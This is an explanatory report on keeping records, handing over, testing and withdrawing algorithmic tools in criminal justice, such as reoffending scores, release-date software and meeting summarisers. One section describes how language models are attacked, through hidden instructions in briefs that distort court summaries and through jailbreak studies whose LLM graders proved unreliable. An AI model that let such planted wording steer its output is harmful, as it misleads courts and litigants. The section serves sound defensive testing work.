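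The review led the government to publish *The AQuA Book*, its guide to checking analysis, in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), adds guidance on AI and other models whose workings are hard to see, on long-term maintenance and on work done by outside suppliers. It also recommends considering a "sunset date", after which nobody should use an analysis without reviewing it.

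These rules require user documentation for every analysis, even if its only user is the analyst who wrote it. They only recommend the fuller documentation that would help "a future analyst", and a team can leave it out if they explain why. That is sensible for a one-off calculation, but a risk score that affects people's liberty is likely to stay in use after its developers have left, so a justice department should make the fuller version compulsory.

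Progress has been uneven. The Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* recounts that in 2014 actuaries assessed how well departments were doing by reading 19 annual reports. Such reports can show that a department has a process, but not that a newcomer could run its models. Nine years after the review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. The apparent doubling may not be real growth, because departments were using six different definitions of "business critical". Only nine of 17 departments had published a register, and 45 of the 75 models the auditors sampled had no public information about them.

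### Records for the public, for auditors and for maintainers

A public notice tells people that a tool exists, what it is for and whom to ask about it. In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what such a notice should contain. A defendant's lawyer might learn from a notice that a probation service uses a risk score, and then ask for the defendant's own result. But the notice won't help an analyst repair the software when it stops working.

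Audit logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened in a case. The Ministry of Justice intends to keep detailed logs of its AI systems' inputs, outputs and important intermediate steps, partly so that staff can check what a system did if someone challenges a decision. With such a log, Glenn Rodríguez's parole board in New York could have seen which answers produced his score. The logs contain personal data, so few people should have access to them. They record what the system did, but not why its designers built it that way.

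Maintainers need working records that explain how to run, test and change the system, including lists of known faults. A public body may have good reason not to publish these lists in full while somebody could exploit the faults, but that never justifies withholding details from the next maintainer. *The AQuA Book* similarly allows departments to leave a model off their public lists if people might change their behaviour on learning of it.

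A public body could keep one kind of record well and another badly. For example, it could publish an excellent notice while the only instructions for rebuilding the model are on a former employee's laptop. Keeping the three kinds of record in separate documents also makes contradictions more likely, so it is safer to write each fact once, in the working record, and copy it into the public notice.

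### What each record prevents

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every dataset should come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a specification sheet. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short equivalent for trained models. Datasheets and model cards are useful to maintainers, who also need several other records.

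| Record | What it contains | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected the data, whom the data cover and what is missing | Building or testing a tool on data that leave out people it will judge |
| Model card | Intended uses, performance for different groups and known limits | Using a score for a decision that nobody tested it for |
| Data lineage | Where each field came from and every change made to it | Misreading a field whose meaning has changed |
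| Version control | Every past version of the code, with who changed it, when and why | Not knowing which formula produced a score |
| Decisions and assumptions logs | Each choice, its reason and who approved it | Undoing a deliberate choice, or keeping one whose reason has gone |
| Handover procedure | The steps for passing on knowledge, access and responsibility | A system with no owner, or an owner who cannot log in |

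Data lineage matters most when a category keeps its name but changes its contents. This happened with the OASys predictor of contact sexual offences when staff began counting new online offences that were not in the data used to build it. If the lineage record had listed the offences that counted as "contact" in the original data, anyone adding a new one would have seen the mismatch.

Without version control, it can be unclear which version of a tool is in use. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of tools in UK criminal justice, describes the fourth version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale but adds that the third "may still be in deployment". Staff in the service presumably knew which one they were using, but a person challenging a score would also need to know, because the two versions can give different scores.

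One tool may use another's output, so version control works better alongside a list of dependencies. The Department for Work and Pensions kept such a list for Pensim2, its model of pensioners' incomes. According to HM Treasury, this "Change Control Matrix" listed every part of the model that a given change would affect. A similar list for OASys would show an analyst that changing the general reoffending score could also change the violence score.

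*The AQuA Book* asks analysts to describe each decision in the decisions log, including when and why they made it and who approved it. In the assumptions log, they should also estimate how much each assumption affects the result and how reliable it is. A successor with two free days can then start with the assumptions that are both influential and doubtful. The price basis and the 1.4 figure in the franchise model would both have been among the first to check.

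### A handover file for a reoffending score

The file below is for an invented score that went live in March 2026.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Conviction or caution for any offence committed within 24 months of starting supervision. Analysts allow another 24 months for cases to finish. |
| Data | People who started supervision between July and December 2021, with court results up to December 2025 |
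| Exclusions | Under-18s and people deported during the 24 months. The software gives them no score. |
| Code | Version 3.2, with the weights, the versions of all other software it needs and 1,000 invented test cases |
| Threshold | A score of 25% or more leads to closer supervision. Managers chose 25% in January 2026 because officers could closely supervise about 4,000 people. |
| Known faults | A blank answer about drugs counts as "no". Scores are too high for people who have gone more than a year without offending. |
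| Next revalidation | 1 March 2027, or sooner if Parliament creates a relevant offence or the form changes |
| Who can switch it off | The head of risk assessment or a named deputy, either acting alone. Officers then follow a written procedure for assessing people without a score. |

Suppose a new online form lets officers skip the question about drugs, and blank answers rise from 2% to 20% of 10,000 assessments. If 30% of the people with blank answers use drugs, the software wrongly treats 600 people as non-users, up from 60. If a "yes" doubles the estimated odds of reoffending, a drug user whose score should be 30% gets about 18% instead and drops below the threshold. A new analyst who has read the file can connect the blanks to the form within minutes. Without the file, the analyst may see a small fall in the average score and conclude that the people on probation have become less risky.

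The outcome entry helps prevent a new analyst from checking the score too early. Suppose 40% of a group reoffend, as the score predicted, but the courts have convicted only 36% after 12 months of waiting. If the analyst waits 12 months instead of 24, the score will look four percentage points too high, and the analyst might "correct" it even though it was right.

If the team records why it chose the threshold, its successors will know when they can change it. If the service hires more officers, managers can lower the threshold and supervise more people closely. A successor who saw only "25%" might assume that research supported that number and leave it unchanged for ten years.

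A deputy should be authorised to switch the system off, because a fault may occur while the person responsible is away. The Ministry's engineering framework requires a named person to be accountable for each model, but lets several people share a project role if necessary. Sharing a role can cover absences, but the franchise competition showed the problems that arise when nobody is sure who is in charge. The file should therefore state who may act alone, and their successors should receive the necessary passwords before they start.

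All of this fits on two pages, with links to the details. A short file is easier to keep up to date, and a new analyst is more likely to read it.

### Evidence on records and staff turnover

Research on software supports the claim that knowledge is lost when staff leave. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) measured how much code was left without anyone who knew it when developers left Google's Chrome browser project and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. The losses were very uneven, and in a bad period a project could lose more than three times the expected amount. Having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%, a modest but useful amount. The study did not measure whether the software became less accurate.

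There is also good evidence that records are often incomplete. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those they filled in least. A maintainer most needs the limitations and test results. Many of these models are hobby projects, though, so the gaps may be smaller in government.

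Public bodies in the UK have been slow to publish notices. The government announced in February 2024 that the transparency standard would be compulsory for central departments, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. That count is now nearly two years old, and it can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because nobody had a full list of the tools that should have been on the register. The 2022 survey of criminal justice tools also lacked a full list. It drew its examples from sources including freedom-of-information requests, news articles and conversations with police officers, and often found too little information to evaluate a tool properly.

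In Arkansas, gaps between a system's design and its code harmed people. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive each week, and many lost hours they relied on to eat, wash and get out of bed. Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the lawsuit revealed two errors. The software did not code cerebral palsy properly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The vendor had also used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems with diabetes.

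These errors came to light only because of a lawsuit, which suggests that the state's own checks were poor. But a model card would probably not have revealed the cerebral palsy error, since it would have described what the software was meant to do. Records made it possible to prove the error, but somebody had to find it by comparing that description with what the code actually did.

The Arkansas and West Coast failures cannot show that better documentation would have made the systems more robust. Investigators look for missing records after a failure, and they usually find some. If 60% of all models had poor records, we would expect to find poor records in about 60% of failures even if the records had no effect. Well-run teams may also keep good records and build good models for the same reasons, such as having enough time.

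No study appears to have given some teams good records and others poor ones, then measured how accurate their systems remained after staff changed. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, but they measured downloads, which rose moderately, rather than accuracy. The Ministry's claim therefore rests only on a plausible mechanism and on failures in which records were missing.

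A better test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant faults in a copy of a risk model and ask analysts who had never seen it to find them, giving only half the analysts the handover file. If the file raised the share who found a given fault from 50% to 70%, a study with about 90 analysts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The government already has some of the materials. According to the Government Analysis Function, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero runs sessions in which analysts examine a deliberately sabotaged model.

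### Tests, rebuilds and rehearsals

Many engineers would reply that teams should write fewer documents and more tests. A sentence such as "blank answers count as no" can become false without anyone noticing, whereas a test that feeds in a blank answer and expects a particular score will fail as soon as somebody changes the rule. Lewis Wilson, chief engineer at the Ministry of Justice (2025), similarly describes good engineering as "a culture of using process, and automation" to make sure software works as it should.

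For the invented score, the software could recalculate all 1,000 test cases after each code change and block the change if any result differed unexpectedly. In Arkansas, testing a handful of invented patients with cerebral palsy might have exposed the error before anybody lost care, provided that someone worked out the correct answers from the designer's specification. If the vendor had instead saved the software's own output as the correct answers, the test would have passed with the error in place and failed when someone corrected it.

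A reproducible build lets a new analyst run one command and get the same model from the same data and code. *The AQuA Book* calls this a "reproducible analytical pipeline" and recommends it for analysis written in code. A successful rebuild shows that nothing essential is missing. Rebuilding may become impossible once a public body has to delete the personal data used to build the model, so teams should also keep the fitted weights and some artificial data. Teams cannot rebuild a supplier's large language model, but they can keep a set of test documents and run the model on them again whenever the supplier changes it, allowing for some variation in the answers.

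Tests and rebuilds do not record why anyone made a choice. They also would not have caught the confusion over prices in the rail franchise, because a rebuilt model would have produced the same 2010 prices and officials could have misread them again. It is therefore best to use tests for anything a computer can check, and short written notes for reasons, limits and responsibilities. This also leaves less prose to go out of date.

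The most direct way to test whether records work is to rehearse the handover before anyone leaves. An analyst from another team, using only the records, could try to rebuild the score, explain one person's result, find a planted fault and switch the tool off in a test environment. The original team would watch without helping and write down every question the analyst asks, since each one shows where the records are incomplete.

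The Ministry of Justice does not yet appear to require this. The questionnaire in its *Development phase activity booklet* covers whether teams' decisions are documented with reasons, whether all inputs are clearly documented and whether analyses are "traceable and reproducible". Teams have to justify or give evidence for each answer, which is better than ticking a box. But no question covers whether an outsider has reproduced the work, and authors are poor judges of whether an outsider could, because they fill gaps in the documentation from memory.

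A rehearsal might take two people a week each year, which is hard to justify for a tool that sorts emails but reasonable for one that affects the supervision of thousands of people. A rehearsal will not pass on all tacit knowledge, so a departing analyst should also spend some time working with their successor. When someone leaves at short notice, the rehearsal may be the only preparation the new team gets.

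### Knowledge that a supplier holds

When a company builds the system, the people who understand it may never have worked for the public body. Those people can leave the company, and the company can go bankrupt, withdraw the product or refuse to answer questions. *The AQuA Book* makes the commissioning department responsible for meeting the book's standards even when a third party does the work. The department can only fulfil that responsibility if its contract entitles it to the information it needs.

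The Ministry's framework requires contracts with AI vendors to uphold its principles and suggests that vendors "provide model factsheets or allow for audits". A factsheet alone is not enough for a tool that affects liberty. The Arkansas vendor mistakenly believed that its software worked as intended, and a factsheet it wrote would have repeated the mistake. An independent auditor with access to the software could have tested whether it worked.

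A good contract would give the public body the specification, the test cases and the list of known faults, and let it run its own tests. The supplier would have to give notice before changing the model, so that staff could test the new version first. The contract would also allow the public body to explain individual scores to the people concerned and to the courts, which COMPAS's secret weights made impossible in Rodríguez's case. When the contract ended, the supplier would have to return all data and logs in a usable format and help train a replacement team.

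Suppliers may charge more for these terms, or refuse because competitors could learn their methods. Confidentiality agreements can address much of that concern, since an auditor can inspect the code without publishing it. A single police force may have too little bargaining power to insist, but several forces buying together could have more. If a supplier still refuses to let anyone test the tool, a court or probation service should buy a different one, because otherwise it could not tell whether a disputed score was right.

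Some contracts place a copy of the source code with an independent company, which releases it if the supplier fails. This arrangement, called escrow, protects the public body only if the copy is complete and current. Code without its data, settings or build instructions may be useless, so the public body should have somebody rebuild the system from the deposited copy when the contract starts and after every major update.

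## Testing, legal duties and the decision to stop using a system

The right to test a supplier's tool is useful only if staff can interpret the results. A tool that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use, and a small test can miss a higher error rate than a large one can.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose software that calculates prisoners' release dates gets all 3,000 test cases right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

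*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If a system passes 3,000 test cases without a failure, analysts can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the limit after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*. One failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

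Prisons in England and Wales carry out about 57,000 routine releases a year. With an error limit of 0.1%, software that made no mistakes in testing could still get 57 of them wrong. To show that it would make fewer than ten mistakes a year, the prison service would need to test it on about 17,000 cases without finding an error.

It would need even more if the cases were not independent. Suppose the 3,000 came from 30 prisons, and the software tended to get all of a prison's cases right or all of them wrong because of how its staff recorded time on remand. The test would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and the limit would be nearly 10%. The limit is also higher for small groups of prisoners than for the whole sample. If only 60 of the prisoners had sentences from more than one court, the limit for people like them would be about 5%.

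If developers fix the failures they find and run the same 3,000 cases again, a clean result shows only that the fixes worked on those cases. They need new cases for a fair test.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the population tested. Suppose software that reads court documents fails on 0.01% of typed pages and 10% of handwritten ones. In a court with only typed pages, it has a 74% chance of completing a 3,000-page test without a failure. In a court where a fifth of pages are handwritten, it will fail on about 2% of all pages, which is 20 times the 0.1% limit.

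The limit also does not apply to an attacker, who does not choose cases at random. If one in 10,000 possible wordings of a brief makes a model leave out the other side's argument, a test on 3,000 random briefs has a 74% chance of missing the problem. A litigant who finds that wording can use it in every brief, and the model may then fail every time.

The rule of three is for rare failures. Reoffending scores are wrong much more often, so a test gives an estimated error rate with a margin of error. For example, 300 errors in 3,000 cases means a rate of 10%, give or take about one percentage point.

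### Choosing a test

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Analysts run the model on old cases they did not use to build it | A model that has memorised its training data | Faults in live data and changes since the old cases |
| Trial in a new place | Analysts run the model on cases from another court or area | Patterns that hold only where the data came from | Later changes and deliberate attacks |
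| Silent running | The tool processes live cases, but staff decide without seeing its output | Broken data feeds and disagreements with staff | How staff will respond to the output |
| Stress test | Testers enter unusual or damaged data | Crashes and wild changes in the output | How often such data will occur |
| Attack by hired testers | Specialists try to make the tool fail | Weaknesses that random cases rarely expose | Weaknesses the testers did not think of |

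A held-out test takes little work because analysts already know the outcomes. But it would probably have missed the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, where live database queries wrongly returned zeros. Running the tool silently on live cases could have exposed the fault before any worker saw a wrong score, if someone had compared the live inputs with the original records.

Silent running also shows where to look for errors. Suppose a fraud tool and staff disagree about 80 of 1,000 claims. Investigators can examine those 80, along with a random 100 of the other 920 in case the tool and the staff have made the same mistakes. A score that predicts reoffending within two years, though, still can't be fully checked against outcomes until the two years have passed.

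After silent running, the next step should be a small trial in which staff see the tool's output, because silent running cannot show how they will use it. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, recommends setting the success criteria before the trial begins and comparing the results with current practice. The agency then formally decides whether to go ahead.

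When hired testers fail to break a system, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on their skill, time and access. Ten days without a successful attack does not give a failure rate. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, distinguish outsiders who can only try inputs and see outputs from internal teams who can inspect the model. Testers should ideally have both kinds of access, because a litigant may only be able to try inputs and see outputs, but a dishonest employee or vendor could inspect the model.

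Suppliers can also tune a product to a known test, as Volkswagen did when it made diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions checks. A public body should therefore keep some test cases secret from the supplier. It should also choose its measure of success in advance, because otherwise the same data could support both sides of a dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica journalists found racial disparities in false positives and the developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups.

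### When a language model marks the test

An attack on a language model can produce thousands of outputs, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to distrust these grades. The researchers used five kinds of attack to try to make four models comply with 100 harmful requests. People then read 6,642 of the outputs that one automated grader had considered harmful, and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful.

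The researchers then tested four other graders on a set in which half of the answers were harmful. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. One grader's accuracy on direct requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model had written the answers. Using several graders did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

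These errors can make an attack look far more successful than it was. One method tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, 10,000 harmless outputs will produce about ten apparent successes. In one comparison, this method looked the most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The four graders were all open models, and newer ones may do better. They marked only outputs that another grader had already flagged, which are probably harder to judge than a typical refusal. The study therefore does not show how accurate graders are across all outputs, or how many harmful outputs the first grader missed. But a court testing a summarising tool must make equally subtle judgements, since a summary distorted by a hidden instruction may look impartial.

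A court can still use a grader to decide what people read first. Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to distort a summary and the grader flags 100. Staff can read all 100, plus a random 300 of the other 1,900. If none of the 300 is a successful attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for successful attacks among the 1,900, or about 19. This estimate depends on choosing the 300 at random, and it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

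### The Ministry of Justice questionnaires

The Ministry of Justice's ethics framework has one questionnaire for developing a model and another for putting it into use. The ministry asks developers whether they have tested the model "for robustness to data drifts and adversarial attacks". They can answer "N/A" if the work is a one-off analysis or nobody will use the model with new data. The ministry also asks whether the appropriate people have approved the error rates.

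The Ministry of Justice's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet* (2025) includes questions about whether the team can monitor the model when outside conditions change, who is accountable for doing so, and what happens if a key indicator crosses a set threshold. The team also has to say whether it can take the model offline and has a fallback plan.

One objection to yes-or-no questions is that they encourage box-ticking, since a team can truthfully answer "yes" after one weak test. The question about drift and attacks covers two different tests, so a team that has done only one cannot accurately answer yes or no. The monitoring question is about whether the team is "confident", so an overconfident team will find it easiest to answer "yes".

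The form requires justification or evidence for each answer, which partly addresses the objection. But acceptable evidence includes "workshop insights", and a record that people discussed attacks is not a test result. The form is therefore useful only if a reviewer can reject weak evidence. The table gives examples for a hypothetical reoffending score.

| Question | Weak evidence | Evidence a reviewer could check |
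|---|---|---|
| Have you tested for drift and attacks? | "We discussed both at the March workshop." | On recent cases from another region, error rose from 21% to 24%. Changing two unverified answers moved 6% of people below the threshold. |
| Who is accountable for monitoring? | "The data science team." | A named analyst and deputy, each with two days a month for the work |
| What happens if an indicator crosses its threshold? | "We will tell senior managers." | If predicted and actual rates differ by more than five points, the analyst tells the head of risk assessment within one working day. |
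| Is there a fallback? | "Officers will use their judgement." | In June, ten officers each assessed five cases without the score. |

The Ministry of Justice's engineering rules are stricter. No AI system may go live until it has passed all required tests, and an internal body called the Technical Design Authority must approve it. Testers must attack systems at risk of manipulation, and audits are required every quarter or year. Under the rules, a critical incident might require suspending the system immediately. The rules are sensible, but the Ministry writes them, applies them to its own projects and decides whether it has followed them.

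### Which rules are binding

Much of the published guidance on testing has no legal force. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) call for thorough testing, plans for system failures and redress for harm. The Council's 2026 guide gives practical steps for applying these principles, but agencies can ignore both documents. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) describes the UK government's AI Testing and Assurance Framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

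Two other sets of rules bind some public bodies. One is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. The other is the EU's AI Act, though most of its relevant duties do not apply yet.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces them | When use should stop |
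|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Criminal Justice guide | Voluntary | Nobody | A pilot reveals rights violations or harms that the agency cannot mitigate |
| UK testing framework | Guidance | Each department | Departments decide, but should have an emergency stop |
| Ministry of Justice engineering rules | Internal policy | The Ministry | A critical incident may require suspension |
| US federal memo | Binding on most federal agencies | Agencies, with oversight from OMB | The agency does not meet the minimum requirements and has no waiver |
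| EU AI Act | Law, with most high-risk duties starting in December 2027 | National authorities | The public body has reason to think the system presents a risk |

#### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The Council on Criminal Justice treats any tool that influences arrest, bail, sentencing or parole as a substantial risk. For these tools it recommends testing by experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency, and a full reassessment every year. A major update, a new use or a drop in performance should lead to an immediate reassessment. Agencies should also be able to freeze the tool and end the contract.

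Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI in Criminal Justice*, a report by a Stanford Law School student research team, that most agencies cannot assemble a team with the expertise to evaluate AI. Shared testing centres would help, and so can a single official with the power to refuse a system. In King County, Washington, the prosecutor Dan Clark decided not to accept police reports written with Axon's Draft One, which works from body-camera recordings. Axon had refused to tell him how often the software made things up. His decision frustrated many of the county's 39 police agencies, but it put the burden of proof on Axon.

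#### The UK

The UK testing framework is more useful as a list of tests to choose from than as a safeguard. According to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a government blog post, testers from across government published a trial version in June 2025 as a baseline that departments could adapt. Boban sets out nine groups of tests, including one for robustness and attacks. Teams should also measure how long it takes to shut a system down completely, because an emergency stop is of little use if it takes days.

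A department that ignores the framework may still break the law, because general laws on data protection and equality apply to AI. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its face-matching software was biased by race or sex. Courts can enforce a duty to check a tool, but usually only after somebody sues.

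#### US federal agencies

The OMB memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that tools for bail, sentencing, parole, probation and detecting benefit fraud are high-impact. Agencies must test such tools before use, monitor them afterwards and give people affected a timely human review where appropriate. If a supplier won't share its code, the agency must test the tool another way, such as by running its own cases through it. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* gives April 2026 as the deadline for meeting these requirements.

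The memo does not bind courts or local police, and federal agencies can avoid some of its requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. An agency can also decide that a tool is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks some AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, even though the OMB memo's list of high-impact uses includes hiring. The federal Bureau of Prisons could similarly argue that staff judgement, not a risk score, was the principal basis for a decision. The memo does not automatically exempt a tool when a human makes the decision, but the argument could still succeed.

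Documents that meet the requirements may also reveal little about how well a system works. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI tools. But the list contains little about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Human oversight also needs staff, and Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who doubts that the department still has enough.

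#### The EU

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to keep automatic logs, and to have a plan for monitoring after release. Many tools used in policing, courts and benefits count as high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most standalone systems and August 2028 for others, and reports that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight have not changed.

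In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real" because they delay demands she considers excessive without fixing them. But the delay is a real change for defendants, because the legal duty to make high-risk tools robust takes effect 16 months later.

Some bans in the AI Act already apply, including one on predicting individual offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes this ban more broadly, as "individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction", which could be read as covering every reoffending score. A score that uses someone's criminal record to support an officer's assessment can still be lawful, but it will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

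Once those duties apply, a public body that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the national authority. The public body will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is much too short for a score that predicts reoffending within two years, because the logs could be deleted long before anyone knew the score was wrong.

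Public bodies may also take on a developer's duties. Mills explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that an organisation takes on these duties when it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. A court that adapted a general chatbot to assess evidence might therefore have to show that the chatbot was accurate and robust, even though the court might know little about how it worked.

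### How Michigan withdrew automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its MiDAS computer system to find people guilty of fraud without human involvement in August 2015, after 22 months. The agency did not finish reviewing the old findings until 2017.

The agency could have stopped the findings much sooner if it had decided in advance to check some of them and to stop if too many were wrong. It eventually reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone. At that rate, if staff had properly investigated ten random findings in the first month, they would have expected to reject eight or nine.

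### A withdrawal rule

The example below uses an invented tool that summarises probation meetings. Suppose 2% of officers' own notes contain a serious error, such as attributing a threat to the wrong person. Managers approved the tool because its summaries contained serious errors no more often than the notes did.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each month, checkers from outside the project compare 300 random summaries with the recordings and count those with serious errors. |
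| Threshold | Eleven or more lead to an investigation, and 15 or more to suspension. A successful attack or a fault that affects a whole group leads to suspension the same day. |
| Who decides | A named senior official or deputy, either acting alone, must suspend the tool. Only a separate panel can allow its return. |
| Replacement | Officers write their own notes, using a short template. |
| Past decisions | Staff review summaries made since the last satisfactory check, starting with those that affected someone's liberty. |

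If the tool's error rate stays at 2%, a sample of 300 will contain about six bad summaries. It will contain 15 or more by chance in fewer than one month in 500, so a false suspension is unlikely. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 53% chance of suspending the tool in any one month and about a 90% chance within three. The lower threshold makes an investigation likely in the first month.

The right threshold for suspending a tool depends on what will replace it. If officers' own notes had serious errors in 8% of cases, suspending a tool with a 5% error rate would make the records worse. Managers therefore need to measure the error rate of the fallback too. They also need to keep staff able to write notes without the tool, because those who rarely do so may lose the skill, as Boban warns. A few weeks each year without the tool would keep them in practice.

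Stopping a popular tool creates a lot of extra work. If it summarises 20,000 meetings a month and saves ten minutes on each, a suspension adds about 3,300 hours a month to officers' workload. That is why many managers would prefer to decide when the time comes, and also why they should choose the threshold before they depend on the tool. They can reduce the extra work by limiting the suspension. For example, officers might still use summaries as reminders but not in risk assessments or reports to a court.

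Fixed thresholds can also give people a reason to call a serious error minor. A written definition of serious error and outside checkers make this harder. The official who decides whether to suspend the tool should not be someone whose career depends on its success.

### Reopening past decisions

Suspending a system prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in people's files. If the invented tool produced 20,000 summaries after the last satisfactory check and 5% were seriously wrong, about 1,000 files would contain a serious error. Checking every summary, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 6,600 hours. If 600 of the summaries had contributed to a recall to prison, a pre-sentence report or a risk score, staff could check those first, in 200 hours, and then the rest.

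The service has to start the review itself, because most people will not know that a summary was wrong or that software wrote it. It also needs the recordings. If it has deleted them, staff should ask the person and the officer what was said and not treat a disputed sentence as fact. Once staff have corrected the record and any score based on it, someone who was not involved in the original decision should reconsider it.

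Some errors will have helped the person, such as a summary that left out a threat. Ignoring these errors would put future victims at risk, so officers should use the corrected facts in later supervision decisions. But it would be unfair to punish someone retrospectively for a mistake they did not make. Errors that led to custody are the most urgent, and staff should review those cases within days, even if the investigation into the software takes months.
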